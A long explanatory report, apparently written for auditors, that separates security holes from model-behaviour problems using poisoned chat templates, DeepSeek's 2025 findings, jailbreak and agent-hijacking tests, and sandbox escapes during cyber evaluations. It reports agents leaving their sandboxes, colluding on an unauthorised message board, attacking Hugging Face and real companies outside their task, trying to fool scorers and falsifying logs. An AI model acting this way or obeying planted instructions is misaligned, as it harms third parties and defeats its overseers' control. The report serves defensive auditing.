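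On the other hand, it is hard to say which software is vulnerable. The sandbox blocks what it should, and the template uses only features that every loader has to support. Fogel and colleagues stress that a system with the fix for CVE-2024-34359 is still fully exposed. They call the attack a different class of vulnerability, but a malicious file is not itself a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. The weakness, if there is one, is that hubs and loaders accept templates without proof of who wrote them. Some people do report such templates as vulnerabilities. Rushit21's *llamafile Inference-Time Backdoor via chat_template* contains an example published for a submission to huntr, the reward platform that also received the Transformers report.

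The weights also contribute, because the model was trained to obey its system prompt and did so even when told to mislead the user. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit, though they do not claim that one causes the other. A developer could reasonably train a model to refuse to deceive its user, whatever the system prompt contains. That would help with the false answers, but less with the coding agent, because adding a script to a web page is an ordinary request.

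Prompt-based defences have performed poorly so far. In one benchmark, adding a warning against injected instructions cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the model then failed every legitimate task.

Such a template is best described as a malicious artefact that causes unwanted behaviour. An auditor should report it to the hub and to whoever published the file, and should not classify it as a fault in the weights. If the model also deceives users whenever a system prompt includes an instruction to do so, that is a separate model-behaviour problem, which replacing the template would not fix.

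An extra instruction in a template can be legitimate. Companies add their own system prompts to templates. Fogel and colleagues found that combining a safety-oriented template with a similar system prompt increased refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%. The auditor has to find out who added the instruction and whether users were supposed to receive it.

### Why a tester can miss a poisoned template

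A behaviour test may well be the first thing to reveal a poisoned template, because a user who gets a strange answer will usually suspect the model before the template. But the test works only if the tester's software uses the same template as the user's.

Suppose the company behind Alder publishes safetensors weights with a clean template, and a volunteer converts them to GGUF and adds a hidden instruction to the template. A tester loads the original release in Transformers, asks a thousand questions and finds nothing wrong. A customer who runs the volunteer's file in llama.cpp gets false answers. The tester's results are correct, but they apply to a different combination of weights and template. The tester can also miss the hidden instruction by running the GGUF file in a program that supplies its own template, or by sending text to the network with no template.

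A test that uses the right file can still miss the changed behaviour if the trigger never appears in the prompts. A thousand factual questions would almost certainly include "What is", so they would probably expose the timdedid models. They would be much less likely to include "make it production ready". Repeating the questions would not help, because without the trigger the model receives the same text as it would from the clean template.

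Reading the template is more reliable. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting it from the GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the one in the developer's original repository, which would expose the ten or so added lines. The comparison requires an official template that the auditor trusts. It also flags harmless changes, so someone has to read the differences. The auditor should take the template from the downloaded file, since Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a poisoned one.

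The free tool *ggufdoctor*, available on PyPI, instead runs the template on a fixed set of conversations and reports whether its output differs from that of the source model's template, or between Transformers and llama.cpp. This works well for catching formatting mistakes and instructions that apply to every conversation. It would miss an instruction whose trigger is absent from the test conversations, for the same reason a behaviour test would.

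Fogel and colleagues tested the Hub's automated checks by uploading several poisoned models. They documented one completed security scan, for a Phi-4 model, and it raised no warning. The scanners treated the template as a harmless setting. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had promised a fix when the paper came out. Düzgün has since released GGUF Radar, which checks a file's template and any data after the last tensor without running the model. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights.

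The same attack can work on a safetensors release, which keeps its template in a separate file. Whatever the format, an auditor should record the exact template, the program that ran it, and the version of the weights so that others can repeat a behaviour test.

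## DeepSeek in 2025: an exposed database and a model that complied with harmful requests

The earlier cases mostly concern model files that people download. Many people instead use a hosted service, where the developer runs the model on its own computers and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests). Such a service also needs databases, web servers and app code, and auditors can't find faults in these by inspecting the model's files.

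DeepSeek offered its R1 model both as downloadable weights and through a hosted service. It released the weights on 20 January 2025, and by 27 January its app was the most popular in the United States, according to the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025). Between 29 January and 6 February, outside researchers reported that a database behind the service was open, that an automated attack could always defeat the model's refusals, and that the iPhone app sent data unencrypted.

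### The open database

The cloud security company Wiz found the database while checking which of DeepSeek's computers anyone on the internet could reach. Its researchers listed about 30 public web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and the documentation. They then checked ports (numbered entrances to a computer) other than the two that websites normally use, and found two open ones that led to a ClickHouse database, a kind often used to store logs. The database required no password. Wiz says the search took minutes. Wiz announced the finding on Wednesday 29 January, according to Fortune (2025).

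One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys (which work like passwords for programs) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found the database had full control of it and could read, change or delete records. Depending on the settings, they might also have been able to read other files on the server, but Wiz did not test this. Wiz says its researchers only listed what was there, though they presumably saw at least a few entries, since Wiz describes the contents.

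Some log entries record only technical details, so the million entries can't be counted as a million conversations. Wiz does not estimate how many people's chats were in the table, or say how long the database had been open. The date of the oldest entry doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek could have started the log before exposing it, or deleted older entries. Wiz reports no evidence that anyone else accessed the database. The Tennessee council warns that attackers may have established a lasting presence in DeepSeek's systems, which is possible but a guess.

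Wiz told DeepSeek about the exposed database, and DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure". Wiz doesn't say how long this took, but a quick fix is plausible because DeepSeek only had to block outside access or require a password. It didn't have to retrain R1 or have users install anything. Closing the database could not recover any data that someone had already copied, and DeepSeek would still have needed to replace any working keys in the log.

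The exposed database was a security vulnerability, but not one specific to language models. An online shop that left its order database open in the same way would also have exposed its customers' data.

### The iPhone app

On 6 February, NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, published its examination of DeepSeek's iPhone app. The iPhone's operating system has a protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections, but NowSecure's analysts, quoted by Gizmodo, said DeepSeek's app switched it off entirely. The app then sent some data about installations and users without encryption, so an attacker positioned between the phone and the server could read or alter it.

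When the app did encrypt data, it used 3DES, an old method that NowSecure calls insecure, with a key written into the app itself. Anyone who takes such an app apart can find the key and use it to decrypt other people's data. The app also left the initialization vector empty and reused it. This value should change with each message so that identical messages look different once encrypted. Otherwise, an eavesdropper can spot repeated messages without the key.

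NowSecure had not finished analysing the Android app, but its founder, Andrew Hoog, told Krebs on Security (2025) that there was little reason to expect the app's design to be very different. The company urged organisations to remove the iPhone app, but described DeepSeek as "high profile, but not unique", because many mobile apps have poor security.

R1 did not cause any of these faults. The app would have sent the same unprotected data if DeepSeek had connected it to a different model, and an update to the app could fix the problem without changing R1's weights.

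### Cisco's 50 prompts

Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought, tested the model itself. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation.

They did not simply type the 50 requests into R1. For each one, a program searched automatically for a jailbreak, a way of presenting the request so that the model no longer refuses. The researchers then calculated the attack success rate:

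attack success rate = requests for which the program found a jailbreak ÷ requests tested = 50 ÷ 50 = 100%.

The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

Cisco published a chart of results for five comparison models, which SecurityWeek lists as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives o1's rate as 26% and Claude's as 36%, while Futurism gives Llama's as 96%. R1 did worst, but Llama, an American model, came close.

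The Tennessee council's report gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 14%, but a reader's comment under Cisco's post gives 86% for ChatGPT. The two figures add up to 100%, so the council probably printed the share of attacks that GPT-4o blocked as the share that succeeded. If so, its report made one of the weakest models in the test look like one of the safest.

### What a 100% success rate means

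Cisco's finding that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" applies to requests made with a jailbreak. Cisco reports no results for the same requests without one, so the test doesn't show how often R1 would answer them when asked directly. Cisco also doesn't say how many attempts the program made at each request, and a program that can keep trying will usually succeed more often. With only 50 prompts, the true rate could be a few points below 100%. The Tennessee report quotes rates of 91% and 45% from other tests of R1.

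The researchers counted affirmative answers, which doesn't show that the answers would work, because a model can agree to explain something dangerous and then get the explanation wrong. One reader reasonably asked which size of R1 Cisco had tested, since DeepSeek had also published smaller models under the R1 name.

Despite these gaps, other evidence supports the conclusion that R1 was easy to jailbreak. *DeepSh*t*, a HiddenLayer report (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), found that a well-known, two-year-old jailbreak worked on R1, though newer models mostly resisted it.

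Cisco's explanation is less convincing. Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have damaged the model's safeguards. But o1 also reasons step by step, and it had the lowest attack success rate in the news reports. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. A commenter on Cisco's post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells a product that tests models in a similar way, and its post recommends that companies buy outside protection.

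### The US government's evaluation in September 2025

Eight months later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a broader comparison, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

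When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1's rate was six points higher in Cisco's test, but the two results aren't comparable because CAISI used different requests and a different attack. CAISI calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model", so the company's other two models presumably did no better.

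CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, not how often either group followed the instructions.

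The announcement is openly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to read the results with caution, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation.

Part of the gap may reflect filters in the American services, since an API can include filters that block a request before the model answers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights and did not use their makers' APIs. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. The distinction hardly matters to a customer choosing between the finished products, but an auditor who wants to know what the training achieved would need to separate the effect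 of the filters from that of the model.

### Who was exposed to each problem

The day after Wiz's announcement, Martin and colleagues distinguished the risks of using DeepSeek's own service from those of running R1 on other machines. The same distinction applies to the later findings.

| Finding | Users of DeepSeek's app | Users of its website | People running R1 themselves | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
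| Open database | At risk | At risk | Not affected | Close outside access |
| Weak encryption in the iPhone app | Affected on iPhones | Not affected | Not affected | Update the app |
| Compliance after a jailbreak | Present | Present | Present | Retrain the model or add filters |
| Custom code needed to load R1 | Not affected | Not affected | At risk if the code changes | Review the code and fix the revision |

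Running R1 on a private machine kept chats out of DeepSeek's database, but loading the model required turning on trust_remote_code, even though its weights were in safetensors format. Martin and colleagues found nothing malicious in DeepSeek's own code. They were more wary of copies and variants, because a search for the model on the Hub already returned more than a thousand results, many uploaded by strangers.

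R1's tendency to comply with harmful requests was part of its weights, so anyone who copied them got the same behaviour. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so people who said they were running it on a laptop usually had one of the smaller models. DeepSeek had made these by training versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's answers. They are different networks, so Cisco's result does not automatically apply to them.

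A company that hosts R1 can put a filter in front of it, which would protect the company's customers but have no effect on anyone else's copy. Huawei and Zhejiang University instead changed the model itself to produce DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. People who had already downloaded R1 would still have to replace it.

Some readers of Cisco's post objected to calling any of this a security risk. One argued that R1 was more secure than o1 because people could run it on their own hardware, which is a good point about privacy. A model that explains how to commit a crime does not expose the user's data, and the likely victims are other people. The objection is weaker when a business builds R1 into a larger system. Cisco's DJ Sampath, quoted in Futurism, says jailbreaks become serious when they cause harm further along in such systems.

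CAISI's local tests suggest that DeepSeek's model itself censored answers, although another commenter said that only the service did. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Because CAISI ran the models locally, no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have caused that result.

### One name for several problems

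Many people learned about these findings together, under the name "DeepSeek". TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports Cisco's result and then states that "the model has already suffered a security breach", but the breach was in the service's database, and R1's weights were already public. The OECD, an international organisation that records AI incidents, put the app's unencrypted data and the jailbreaks into a single title, *DeepSeek AI App Exposes Unencrypted User Data, Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* (2025). Its entry on the exposed database, *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), treats the exposure as an AI incident because the app uses an AI model, a criterion that would cover almost any leak at an AI company.

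The Tennessee council's report had more practical importance because it advised a state government. It lists both R1's jailbreak results and the Android app's weak encryption under "Core Security Vulnerabilities". It concludes that the "APPLICATION has MANY serious security flaws", but it recommends blocking every known variant of DeepSeek's models as well as the app. It also warns that attackers could take data from the AI servers if the state used DeepSeek "or derivative tools", though those servers would belong to the state if it ran a derivative on its own computers.

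A ban on the models may still have been reasonable, given the evidence on harmful answers. The council was also right to worry that suppliers might send state data to DeepSeek's API without saying so. Its confusion of the categories did not cause the ban, since Tennessee had blocked DeepSeek on 30 January, before Cisco or NowSecure published anything.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also combined the issues in one accusation, but it separated their causes more carefully, blaming the app for sending data to China and the model for censorship. Canada's University of Waterloo made the distinction clearer in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025). It told its staff and students to remove the app from their phones because of its weak encryption, and did not present this as a fault in R1.

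Confusing the three problems probably did little harm to people who only used the iPhone app, because all three affected them and deleting the app was a sensible response. It was more likely to mislead an organisation deciding whether to host R1 itself. The flaws in the database and the app were no reason to avoid the model's weights, and fixing them would not have made R1 harder to jailbreak.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

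The 2025 results are for models that DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. Its report covers capability and cost but includes no jailbreak tests.

In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI reported tests of V4 Pro in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused all their direct requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One of these jailbreaks had circulated publicly for the earlier V3.2 and worked on V4 Pro without changes.

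This test included the direct requests missing from Cisco's report. A tester who used only those requests would have called V4 Pro perfectly safe, but reporting only the jailbreaks might have given the impression that it never refused anything.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so any protections the hosted service had at the time did not stop the attacks. DeepSeek could add a filter to the service, but the researchers point out that nobody can patch copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak may keep working on those copies indefinitely.

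In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model with several rivals, including DeepSeek V4. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI thought it potentially more resistant to both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it tested. A Chinese model, or one with public weights, therefore need not have weak resistance. CAISI adds that people who host an open model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, however well it resists jailbreaks.

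This time CAISI also stated that it had tested the American models with their services' filters on and run the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. It warned that tests through DeepSeek's own API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

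## When testing a model's behaviour exposes real security holes

Different teams tested DeepSeek's model and examined the service around it. But a single test can produce both kinds of finding if it gives the model a computer to use and the model runs into a security hole. The auditor then has to report both the hole and what the model did with it.

### OpenAI's broken exercise in 2024

OpenAI described an early example in its 2024 system card for o1, which reported the model's safety tests. Some tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a target computer and retrieves a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. In one exercise, a bug stopped the target from starting, but a misconfiguration gave o1 access to the host machine's controls. The model used them to start the target in a way that revealed the flag.

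The exposed controls were a security vulnerability in OpenAI's test environment. The model's behaviour is harder to classify. OpenAI called it benign and comparable to ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power seeking, because o1 had gained extra access when its goal proved impossible. o1 had been instructed to carry out a break-in, and the machine belonged to the tester. The main damage was to the test, since capturing the flag no longer proved that o1 had the skill the exercise was meant to measure.

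### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in another OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to capture a flag by exploiting a known weakness in a program. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it normally includes for customers, to measure the models' full abilities.

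According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, and continued until 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

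Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own systems, and connected that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later summary of about 17,600 recovered actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

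OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received around 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

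SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent confirmed it. Hugging Face's logs and METR's investigation now support the main facts of the break-in. METR did not check OpenAI's explanation of how training produced the behaviour, or OpenAI's planned fixes.

### Holes in the test environment

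The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines and that could reach the internet. Artifactory had flaws that neither company knew about. They included request forgery (making a server send requests on someone else's behalf), privilege escalation (gaining more rights than an account should have) and unsafe deserialisation, which malicious pickles also exploit. JFrog was responsible for these flaws and discussed them in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports nine flaws, all since patched.

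Other weaknesses were in OpenAI's own setup. The company had given many separate test runs the same Artifactory credential, and the agents first used this shared access to leave each other notes, without exploiting any flaw. As METR understands it, Artifactory was never designed to stop its users from communicating, so JFrog could patch every flaw in it without making it a reliable barrier between agents. One of OpenAI's machines also ran a version of Linux with a publicly known vulnerability.

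Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several warnings. One internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaw it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents soon recreated the message board by a completely different mechanism.

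### Holes in Hugging Face's dataset processing

Hugging Face runs programs that read the datasets people upload. Like model loaders, these programs must open untrusted files, but a successful attack compromises the platform's machine instead of a user's.

The agents exploited two main weaknesses there, both in Hugging Face's own systems. A file disclosure flaw returned private files from the processing machine, and a template injection flaw, of the same class as the one in llama-cpp-python, let the agents run commands. Hugging Face described both as ways to run code in its first announcement, but corrected this for the file disclosure flaw in a later summary. OpenAI's report supports the correction. The Diffusers flaws that Zafran published the same month were in different software and have no reported connection to the intrusion.

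The agents also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and an application that had no login and belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Patching Hugging Face's code would not have fixed either problem.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. An auditor could reasonably report those refusals too, although they may have come from filters around the models rather than from the weights.

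### What the agents did outside their task

Each agent's task in ExploitGym was to attack one program in a sandbox, and nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then returned to its goal. Another agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A third agent then sent a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

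The transcripts contain many plans to fool the scorer, so Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered the work cheating is not a good general explanation. METR also found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. METR's explanation is more convincing because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face saw mostly their actions. The agents' aim affects the fix, since keeping the solutions secret would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the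 attack could not have improved any agent's score.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks therefore came up far more often than the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as often.

Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable, but METR also found that agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

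OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' conduct: cheating to earn reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the research model's training runs went on, and that some earned rewards by doing so. Training had strengthened this tendency before the evaluation began, which supports calling the conduct a model-behaviour problem.

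| Finding | Owner | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | JFrog | Security vulnerabilities |
| Shared credential and weak separation between agents | OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities in the test environment |
| Tasks with no solution | The benchmark's makers and OpenAI | Fault in the test |
| File disclosure and template injection in dataset processing | Hugging Face | Security vulnerabilities |
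| Access tokens left in public | The tokens' users | Exposed credentials |
| Attacks on systems outside the task | OpenAI | Model-behaviour problem |

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incident dated from April.

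The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available, so the models didn't have to break out of the environment. They then exploited basic weaknesses in the attacked organisations' systems, such as poor passwords and services that required no login.

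In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in every run that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to go further. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

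An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic considers this the best of the three responses but says the model should have stopped earlier.

### Configuration or conduct

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic has a reasonable case, because the instructions were false, the exercise required an attack, and a convincing simulation is supposed to look real. If Irregular's environment had been closed, none of the three organisations would have suffered a breach.

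But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic says that models in this position assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The internal model stopped, which shows that open internet access did not force a model to keep attacking. Anthropic rightly warns against ranking the models on this evidence, since each faced a different scenario. Running all three in the same simulated scenario would allow a fairer comparison.

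Misconfiguration explains even less of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get out, then attacked another company while some of them questioned whether they were allowed to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. The tendency also seems to extend beyond OpenAI's research model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested trying to cheat in cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of cases.

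Blaming only the models would be equally wrong. Hugging Face's dataset flaws existed before the agents found them, and a human attacker could have used them. A model's tendency to attack also depends heavily on the software around it. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The experiments were preliminary, OpenAI has an interest in the result, and "could" may describe the best case. Still, if the effect is anywhere near that size, someone who looks only at the weights will miss a large part of the cause.

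### Two reports on one event

OpenAI's failed repair in early July is the best evidence for reporting security holes and model-behaviour problems separately. The company treated the Artifactory outage as a security incident, closed the holes it had found and told JFrog about the flaw. But the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them, and by 8 July they had found other holes. A second report to the people who train the models might have led OpenAI to keep the evaluations closed. Some staff had seen the agents' message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand its importance.

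Changing the first model would have left the holes open to others. On 19 July, a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Retraining the first model would not have prevented this. JFrog's other customers also needed its patches, whether or not they used AI agents.

The two reports should refer to each other, because a security hole can help create a behaviour problem. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. That model had a chance to practise using the weaknesses in its training environment. Closing the holes stopped further practice but could not remove what the model had already learned.

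### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. It could not correct the model's weights because the model was not its own.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and required stronger sandboxes for risky code. It now restricts network access in two separate layers, so an agent should not be able to get out if one fails. To address the model's behaviour, the company locked away the research model's weights and stopped training it. It says it is adding training against cheating and unauthorised access, and will intervene in a training run if bad behaviour exceeds limits it is setting.

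OpenAI has also expanded automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour already knowing what had happened, and a different kind of misconduct might be harder to spot.

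Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised closer monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on its testing partners. It also plans to give its models more training on the kind of persistence that Mythos 5 showed with the PyPI package. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's own August update describes a narrower pause, lasting several weeks and covering its higher-risk training environments.

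### Securing the auditor's own test environment

The danger in these cases came from what the model did after loading, unlike with the kernel flaw in Transformers. An auditor testing an agent has to assume it may try to leave the test environment, especially if the agent's task is to attack something and the usual safeguards are off.

Telling a model it has no internet access does not remove that access. Anthropic says checking every possible connection before its tests began could have prevented the breaches. That check should include supporting services, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a package store. Each run also needs its own credentials, with no more access than the task requires, and the environment should contain no passwords that work elsewhere.

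Auditors should check the task as well. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Auditors should test whether each exercise can be solved and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish. These steps may make misconduct less likely, but they can't replace isolation, because some of OpenAI's agents recognised the boundary and crossed it.

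Someone also has to watch the test while it runs and have the authority to stop it. Anthropic discovered its earliest breach about three months after it happened, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June but let the run continue. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones.

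After an escape, the auditor should keep the network records as well as the model's transcript. METR found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors used. The auditor should also discard the affected scores, since an agent that captures a flag by a route outside the exercise has not shown that it can solve the exercise.

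## How reporting programmes classify the two kinds of finding

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company and JFrog could handle the vulnerabilities in their own software through ordinary security procedures. It was less clear where to report the behaviour of OpenAI's model, because no procedure for behaviour problems is as widely accepted as CVE is for software flaws. Researchers and companies disagree about whether to list behaviour problems in the same catalogue as software flaws, create a separate process for them, or accept both kinds of report on one form.

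### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers exploitable weaknesses in a product, and the second covers conditions "or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

The second part does not clearly cover jailbreaks, even though most developers have a policy against their models writing malware. The rules don't define "security policy", but their examples of a security impact include an attacker gaining access and a target becoming less available. Someone who gets Alder to write malware has not yet gained access to anything.

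Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A model's trained refusals are not exactly a detection method, but they are imperfect in much the same way. Someone could cite Cisco's test to argue that the exception applies to DeepSeek's R1, but would still have to show a security impact.

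The rule on detection also applies to pickle files. A malicious file that gets past a scanner does not normally count as a vulnerability in the scanner, because scanners are known to miss some attacks. The 2025 flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader did count, because PyTorch had offered that loader as a barrier against malicious files.

Assigning bodies should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if it is surprising or poorly documented, but they may make an exception for one that is well documented and widely known. They should not treat an authorised user's well-documented change to a setting as a vulnerability. If a publisher's malicious code runs, that is therefore a vulnerability in Transformers when the user has left trust_remote_code off, but not when the user has turned it on.

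Some security vulnerabilities never receive a CVE identifier. The CVE rules advise against assigning one to a product that was never publicly available, which would exclude the shared credential in OpenAI's test environment. It is less clear whether DeepSeek's open database would qualify. ClickHouse, the database program, was not necessarily at fault if DeepSeek had configured it badly, but DeepSeek's service was a public product and the exposure could have caused significant harm. An auditor therefore shouldn't take the absence of a CVE as evidence that a finding concerns the model's behaviour.

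Under the rules, an assigning body that still can't decide whether an issue qualifies after a reasonable effort should issue an identifier so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. If people come to agree about such an issue, the Program must consider changing its rules. Jailbreaks are a poor fit for the catalogue today, but this process could change that.

### Who assigns the identifier

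More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software makers that deal with flaws in their own products, while others are research groups, bug bounty platforms or national response teams.

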